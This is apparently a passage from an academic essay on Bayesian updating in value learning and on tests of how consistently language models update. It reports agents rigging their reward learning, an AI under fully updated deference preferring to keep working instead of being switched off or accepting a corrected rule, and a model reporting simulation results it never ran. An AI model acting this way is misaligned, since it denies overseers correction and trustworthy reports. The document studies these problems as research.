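The artificial adviser can solve the problem by treating the answer as evidence. Suppose a client who prefers candour will choose candour with probability 0.8 after the neutral question and 0.9 after the loaded one. For a client who prefers comfort, the probabilities of choosing candour are 0.2 and 0.5. If the adviser starts with credence 0.5 in V and conditionalizes on the answer, it gets these credences in V.

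| Question | Probability that he chooses candour | Credence if he chooses candour | Credence if he chooses comfort | Expected later credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Loaded | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

This process also meets a stronger condition, which Armstrong and colleagues call being uninfluenceable. It means that the facts about the world determine how probable each reward function is, and the agent only finds out about those facts. If μ is a possible environment and h is a complete history of what the agent did and observed, then

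P(R given h) = Σ P(R given μ) × P(μ given h),

where R is a reward function and the sum runs over the environments.

Conditionalizing does not guarantee this when the agent can change the facts. Suppose the loaded question would give some clients a taste for candour, and the agent's task is to serve whatever taste the client has afterwards. The agent may conditionalize and correctly expect its credence that the client wants candour to be 0.7 after the loaded question and 0.5 after the other. No bookie could exploit these credences, yet the agent can influence which taste it will have to serve by choosing which question to ask.

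A process can be unriggable and still open to manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if its side loses. The two possible reward functions, one for a white win and one for a black win, each have probability 1/2 whether or not the agent does this, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the reward anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

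Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse, that with a large enough set of possible environments, every unriggable process has the same expected reward function after each history as some uninfluenceable process. That uninfluenceable process may need strange rewards, such as 1.5 times the reward for one career minus 0.5 times the reward for another.

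Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking is worth 10 if banking is the right career, and medicine is worth 1 if medicine is. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1. The child asks the mother and gets 9, instead of the 1 it would get by asking the father. But compared with asking the father, asking the mother brings 9 instead of 10 if banking is the right career, and 0 instead of 1 if medicine is. The child thus accepts a certain loss by every standard it might adopt, which resembles a Dutch book.

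An agent with an unriggable process never chooses such a loss. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the process is riggable, its reward functions can always be replaced with others, without changing its structure, so that the agent would choose one. The child brings the loss on itself by trying to influence what it learns, without a bookie to set it up.

### The parental-advice experiment

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a grid of twelve squares. A robot can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracts 0.1 from its reward. The father stands one square away and the mother two squares away in the other direction. An ordinary agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and if it asks neither, it stays evenly divided between the careers. A "counterfactual" agent adopts whatever the mother would say if it went straight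 to her, which makes its learning process uninfluenceable. The experimenters stipulated that the mother's answer was correct. They trained both agents by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method, and repeated the training 1,000 times for each setup.

| What the agent knows in advance | Ordinary agent | True value | Counterfactual agent | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks mother, takes money | 9.5 | Takes money at once | 9.9 |
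| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody, takes money | −0.1 | Takes stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Asks father, follows his answer | 2.45 | Asks mother, follows her answer | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks father, follows his answer | 5.2 | The same | 5.2 |

When both parents will say "doctor", the ordinary agent is certain that it would hear that answer. Its credence in banking is still 0.5, although it knows that asking either parent would lower it to 0. If it doesn't ask, it values the money at half of 10 and so expects 4.9, whereas asking would leave it with at most the 1 from the stethoscope. An agent with a proper credence about which career is right would already have a credence of 0 in banking, and would gain nothing by not asking.

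When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, but the ordinary agent can still influence it. The agent asks the father only because he is nearer, and expects a value of 5.2. The mother disagrees with him half the time, which lowers the true value to 2.45. These figures assume that the mother is right, so they illustrate the theory but are not independent evidence that it describes real systems.

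### Correction while the agent is running

The counterfactual method works for any learning process if its designers can say exactly what would have happened under some default policy and can precisely define every term used to describe the process, including "asking" and "parent". Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable".

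Suppose the client can tell the artificial adviser at any time to read his complaints differently. Whether he does will depend partly on which reports the adviser sends him and how it describes its own work, since these affect what he notices. If he would change its rule with probability 0.7 after one report and 0.3 after another, the adviser's expected later credence will usually depend on which report it sends. This can happen without deception, because almost anything the adviser does may affect what he thinks needs correcting.

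Its designers therefore have to choose between making the learning process uninfluenceable and keeping the power to amend it. To make it uninfluenceable, they must specify in advance which preferences go with every possible state of the world, including the normative assumptions that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, nobody can derive from observing behaviour. If they get an assumption wrong, or leave out the client who wants the adviser to ask each time, the agent will go on learning coherently from a mistaken starting point. If they keep the power to amend the process, they can correct such errors, but the agent may then have reason to influence the amendments. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for "almost unriggable" processes that are easier to modify, but do not offer one.

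Being open to correction doesn't in itself violate the martingale property. The first adviser could reasonably defer to the opinion she would have after a weekend with her predecessor, even though she couldn't say how she would reach it. An artificial agent could treat its designers' amendments in the same way, as long as its behaviour didn't affect what it expected them to decide. A problem arises when the agent can choose among several predecessors and picks the one most likely to give it an opinion that is easy to act on.

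### The off-switch game

An agent might accept correction because it thinks people know more than it does about what they want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this idea in 2017 with the off-switch game. In the game, a robot can act, do nothing, or propose the action and let a human approve or reject it. The robot wants whatever the human wants but is unsure how much the human would value the action.

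*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) explains the off-switch game with an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, a robot assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice will approve with probability 0.6, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. If she rejects it, the value is 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

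Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human approves exactly those actions that are worth at least 0 to her, deferring to her never has a lower expected value than acting or doing nothing. Deferring has a strictly higher expected value if the robot assigns positive probability both to the action being good for her and to its being bad. The result is close to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes an expected-utility maximizer worse off in expectation, if the agent is certain to conditionalize. Maher's result about when to prefer conditionalization has a similar basis.

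Neth argues that these assumptions are too strong. Agents that follow some other decision theories, such as those that give extra weight to the worst outcome, may prefer to avoid information. Even an expected-utility maximizer may refuse free information if it thinks it might update in some way other than conditionalization. Neth thinks that advanced agents should allow for this possibility, because exact conditionalization is often too hard to compute and any physical system can malfunction. An agent that doubts its own update rule, like the people in Briggs's account who distrust their later credences, may then lose its reason to ask.

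Deferring can also be worse than acting if the agent may misunderstand the answer. The last column of the table gives the value of deferring if Rob has a 2 percent chance of mishearing "yes" as "no" or the reverse.

| Rob's range for the booking's value | Book without asking | Defer | Defer, with a 2% chance of mishearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 17.48 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 39.68 |
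| 20 to 40 | 30 | 30 | 29.4 |

Rob should ask when its uncertainty is widest, even though it may mishear. When the range is −10 to 90, asking gains it only 0.5, which a small chance of error outweighs. When the range is narrowest, it has nothing to learn from Alice's answer, so any chance of mishearing makes asking worse. Neth also notes that the standard argument assumes asking doesn't change what Alice wants. That assumption failed when a loaded question changed the client's taste.

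### Fully updated deference

The last row of the table illustrates a problem that AI safety researchers call fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI whose task is to maximize whatever its owner has written in a sealed envelope. The AI guesses that the goal is to make paperclips, and makes some. When the owner says this is wrong, it stops, because it thinks he knows what is in the envelope.

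The AI has this reason to obey only as long as the owner knows something that it doesn't. It can treat his objections as evidence, along with everything else it sees him do. Once it has learned all that its rule can from this evidence, it no longer expects his instructions to be better than its own judgement. If any uncertainty remains that no evidence could resolve, the AI will act on the probability-weighted average of the remaining possibilities, as if it had a fixed utility function. If it foresees this, it may already prefer to keep working and learn by observing people rather than let them switch it off.

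The difficulty is greater when people want to change the rule itself. Suppose the artificial adviser's table has rows only for candour and comfort, and after several hundred reports its credence in candour has settled at 0.2. Its designers realise that some clients want it to ask each time, and offer it a new table with a third row for that preference. The agent can treat the offer as evidence about the client, but its present rule only lets it shift credence between candour and comfort. After that shift, it expects its current credences to be more accurate than any the new table would give it. The agent sees the new table much as the first adviser sees the second adviser's plan, and has no reason under its own rule to accept the table.

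If the designers also made the agent uncertain about its rule, it would need a wider prior over possible rules and a way of telling from people's behaviour which rule was right. If that prior contained a mistake, the agent would have the same reason to resist having it corrected. Making the evidence about people's preferences uninformative wouldn't help either, because the agent defers only if it thinks that what people do reflects what they want.

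Supporters of building uncertain agents reply that the argument assumes a bad prior. If the agent gives some credence to people's true preferences and interprets the evidence correctly, it will come to serve those preferences well. A capable agent might then be right that switching it off would leave people worse off. A bad prior is indeed the source of the problem, but people want to be able to correct an agent mainly because they may have given it one. The agent's uncertainty protects them from gaps in its knowledge that they anticipated, but not from mistakes they made in specifying that uncertainty.

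Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, takes much the same view. He considers the problem of fully updated deference a good argument that, in the limit of unlimited evidence, uncertainty about what people value doesn't avoid the basic difficulties of value learning. Someone still has to write down a learning procedure that gives the right answer in that limit. He allows for more optimism if the limit is far off, or if research on human judgement keeps improving the prior as AI systems advance. He also thinks it plausible that an agent could learn people's narrower preference for being able to correct it, in which case fully updated deference might not be a serious problem. The agent would then accept correction because it values doing so, even when it had nothing left to learn from the people correcting it.

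In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) proposes building this acceptance into the agent's reward. Roughly, he calls a goal corrigible if the agent would choose the same actions whether or not proper requests could change its goal. His method first estimates how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent could refuse all changes without any loss. It then gives the agent that estimate as an immediate reward, plus a small bonus for accepting changes, and makes later rewards irrelevant to its choices.

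Suppose completing a task is worth 10, preventing a request to stop subtracts 1, and the bonus is 0.1. If people are going to ask the agent to stop, the original goal gives it 10 for ignoring the request, 9 for preventing it and 0 for obeying it. The new reward gives it 10.1 for starting the task and obeying the request, 10 for starting the task and ignoring the request, and at most 9.1 for preventing the request. The agent therefore starts the task and stops when asked.

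Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include preventing changes, and that under a further condition it doesn't reduce performance before a change arrives. Unlike in the off-switch game, the agent doesn't have to share people's values or be uncertain about them. But the method gives the agent no way to tell a good change from a bad one, so it would accept a worse table from its designers as readily as a better one.

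## How consistently existing language models update

Nobody writes an update rule for a language model, as somebody did for the agents in the previous section. A developer trains a neural network to predict text, and the training sets billions of numerical weights that determine the probability the network assigns to each possible continuation of the text so far. With its weights fixed, a model follows a rule of a kind, a function from text to probabilities for the next piece of text. But the theory's update rules go from evidence to credences in propositions, and a user can ask about the same proposition in different words. Only experiments can show whether a model has anything like such a rule.

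### Credences that depend on how one asks

An agent needs credences before it can update them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They asked 14 such questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, each in a separate session, and calculated the largest profit a bookie could guarantee by betting against the answers. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range, 0.3833 to the next range up and 0.8167 to the two combined. The last figure should have equalled the sum of the first two, 0.7833, so the bookie could guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

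The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions to GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers became less coherent when the person asking added that their phone battery was at 70 percent, and much less coherent when the person said their gut feeling was that the probability was around 70 percent. When all 14 questions were in one query, the incoherence almost disappeared.

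Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast when they tested three models on 30 sets of related questions about future political, economic and social events. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers broke the probability axioms more than half the time for almost every combination of model and axiom. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

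This failing is distinct from bad updating. It exposes a model to an ordinary Dutch book, with all the bets made at once, and an agent without it could still respond badly to evidence. But it complicates any test of updating, because a model whose credence depends on which chat one asks in has no single prior from which to measure a change. Within one chat, the better models are coherent enough that it makes sense to ask how they update.

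### Drift without new evidence

An agent with the martingale property expects its probabilities to stay the same on average, so researchers can test for the property without knowing any right answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Each model sampled each answer from its current probabilities and could see its earlier answers. The researchers took the probabilities directly from the network instead of asking the model to state them. A model's own random samples are not evidence about the question, so its average probability for each option should stay where it began. On a commonsense question, Llama's averages drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

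Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in two ways. They added to the prompt a few "seed" answers that the model had given independently beforehand, and they fine-tuned the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. The table gives Llama's results on one set of commonsense questions. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

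| How Llama answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Once, directly | 78% | 0.107 |
| Repeatedly, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 |
| Repeatedly, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
| After fine-tuning, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 |

Five seeds reduced the drift but left Llama worse calibrated than when it answered once. Kim and colleagues accept that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian updating but doesn't guarantee good probabilities. A model that never changed a bad answer would also have the property.

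He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for drift while a model reasons in words. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. A separate GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly the text endorsed a claim. They then fitted a straight line that predicts the change in this belief from its starting value:

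change = M × starting belief + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.1 and a model starts at 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on another, its belief on the first will rise on average by 0.05 more per step than its belief on the second. A positive score means beliefs tend to move further towards the side they started on, which He and colleagues call entrenchment.

The study used three kinds of question: forecasts from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper, and value-laden opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post a view and invite others to argue against it. When a model reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject gave a positive score.

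The effect was stronger for values than for forecasts. The average score for a model reasoning alone was 0.103 on value-laden questions and 0.037 on forecasts. With no special prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.067 on values and only 0.002 on forecasts. All 18 combinations of model and prompt had statistically significant positive scores on values, and the critical prompt, which told the model to challenge its first opinion, did not consistently change those scores. If a slope of 0.103 held for five steps, a gap of 0.2 between two starting beliefs would grow to about 0.33. When two copies of a model debated each other, only 4 of the 18 scores on values were significant, and DeepSeek R1's score with the critical prompt was negative.

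A positive score doesn't prove that a model updates badly. The martingale property concerns the change an agent expects by its own credences, whereas the score measures the changes that actually occurred over many questions. Suppose an adviser gives credence 0.6 to each claim in a group of which 80 percent are true, and 0.4 to each claim in a group of which 20 percent are true. If she conditionalizes on good evidence, her credences in the first group will rise on average and those in the second will fall. She will get a positive score because her starting credences were too close to 0.5, even though she updated correctly.

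The forecasts are evidence against this explanation, because an adviser whose starting opinions were too timid would become more accurate as she moved. He et al. found that set-ups with scores further from zero forecast less accurately. At a score of about 0.04, the forecasts were worse than answering 0.5 every time. Nobody can check accuracy on the value-laden questions, because they have no agreed answers, so timid starting opinions might explain part of the drift there.

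The score can also miss a fault. If a model's beliefs rose by the same amount regardless of where they started, the constant would absorb the rise and M would be 0. The second adviser, who can foresee that his credence will rise by 0.06 on average, would also score 0 if all his credences rose by that average amount.

### Too little movement and too much

Other experiments give a model new evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models from five families that had only been pre-trained to predict text. In a typical item, the question is whether a speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the remark "I prefer reading social observers." Imran and colleagues used the model's word probabilities to calculate how probable each author was before and after the remark, and how probable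 the remark was given each author. By Bayes' theorem, the remark should multiply the odds between the authors by the ratio of its probabilities given each author.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the update that Bayes' theorem requires and the update the model makes, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Across 6,460 comparisons, it ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion weights. Larger models generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size.

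But a correlation doesn't measure how far a model moves. A model would have a perfect coefficient even if it always moved its log odds only half as far as it should. Every model moved too little, and those in the paper's main table moved on average between 0.30 and 0.48 of the required distance. Even at 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 4 would only about double them. The cautious adviser, who discounts both complaints and their absence, also moves a little over a third of the way.

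Imran and colleagues aren't sure why this happens. The shortfall was larger when the wording of the evidence was more improbable, so their test sentences may be part of the cause. They also doubt that the probability of a string of words is a good measure of a belief that would guide action. The models they tested were small even by the standards of 2025, and none had gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

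How well a model updates can also change during a conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same coefficient to games in which a model must work out an opponent's type or hidden card. In the early rounds, the model's internal beliefs followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than its stated beliefs did. Both then followed it less closely as play continued. The coefficient for internal beliefs fell below half its initial value by the tenth round of simple repeated games and by the third turn of more complex ones.

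Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite fault to the one Imran and colleagues found. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 search for the best protein variant, catalyst or set of reaction conditions. In each of ten rounds, the models chose a batch of experiments and saw the results. GPT-5-mini read the models' reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient was to belong to the best combination.

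One of Akke and colleagues' measures compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty disappears. An agent whose probability goes from 0.3 to 0.7 and back has moved a long way but is as uncertain as before. For an agent with the martingale property, the two quantities, measured in squared terms, are equal on average. The models' beliefs moved too much at every step, and about three times as much on the first update as on later ones. This happened even when the researchers removed all the chemistry and described the options as cars, trees and birds.

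They also used the Martingale Score, after correcting a bias in it. If a judge misreads a steady credence of 0.5 as 0.6, the next reading will probably be closer to 0.5, so the credence will seem to have fallen. When they simulated an ideal Bayesian and added errors of this kind, it scored −0.035, as if it over-reacted to evidence. After the correction, it scored 0.002, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The corrected scores for the five models were still negative. At least if the judge's errors at different steps are independent, the bias pushes scores down, so it can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

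The two sets of results are compatible because He and colleagues studied models reasoning without new data, whereas Akke and colleagues gave theirs new data every round. But these findings, together with those of Imran and colleagues, make it hard to describe language models by one simple rule, such as "discount all evidence by half." The studies used different models and different ways of measuring belief, so nobody can yet say which difference matters most.

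### Calculating a posterior on request

Language models do much better when they can work out the answer explicitly. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein, gave models a prior over the classes, the probabilities of every experimental result and the results of up to six experiments, and asked for the resulting credences. In a second task, the models played Twenty Questions about animals, and the researchers calculated the correct credences from each model's own probabilities for the answer to each question.

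None of the five models tested this way updated accurately when it had to answer immediately. By the end, a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments gave the true answer a probability that was, on average, more than 0.3 higher than the models did. When three of the models could write out their reasoning first, they came close to the exact credences in the protein task, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. In Twenty Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

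A harder protein task had no exact formula, so it required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for one, but without a way to run code, it reported results from simulations it had not run. When it could use Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

The protein results show that these models can apply Bayes' theorem to numbers in a prompt. A model could do this without having an update rule of its own, just as a student can get every conditional probability right in an exam and still ignore evidence against her political opinions. Twenty Questions comes closer to testing how a model itself updates, and even the best model became less consistent in that test after about ten pieces of evidence.

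### Faults, actions and retraining

A foreseeable drift in a model's opinion is a fault in updating, but it doesn't show that the model has decided to adopt another rule. The second adviser compares two responses to a complaint and chooses to move to 0.4. A model that grows more confident in its opinion as it reasons has made no such comparison, and its weights don't change. The experiments by He, Kim, Akke and their colleagues never offered a model a choice between rules, so they don't show whether a model would defend its present way of updating, as an agent with an immodest method would, or give it up when someone pointed out a flaw.

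A model's stated probability may also not guide its actions. Akke and colleagues estimated beliefs a second time from the experiments the models chose, and these estimates correlated at 0.76 with the beliefs in the models' reasoning. The text the judge read often included the final choices, which may have raised the correlation. The models mentioned exploring new options in 92 percent of their reasoning, but how strongly they intended to explore did not correlate with how far their choices differed from what they had already tried.

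It is hard to infer a model's beliefs from its actions because actions also depend on preferences, a difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann described for people. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt by Yamin and colleagues to find the preferences that best reconcile a model's stated beliefs with its decisions. The models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user had specified. A model that states a credence of 0.25 but acts as if it were 0.4 may therefore be misreporting its belief, or it may be acting on preferences the user didn't specify.

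Within a conversation, a model's response to evidence depends on the text so far and on weights that the conversation doesn't alter. The developer can change those weights by retraining, and so change how the model updates, without the model having any control over it. Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning is a small example. Another, which bears directly on value learning, is a proposal by Linlu Qiu and colleagues to train language models to imitate an ideal Bayesian reasoner. As He and colleagues report, Qiu and colleagues found that the models did not revise their beliefs about a user's preferences over several rounds in the way Bayesian theory requires.

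Such training changes the update rule from outside, as when the designers of the artificial adviser replace its table. It can alter both a model's starting credences and its response to evidence, and testing only the final answers can't separate the two effects.
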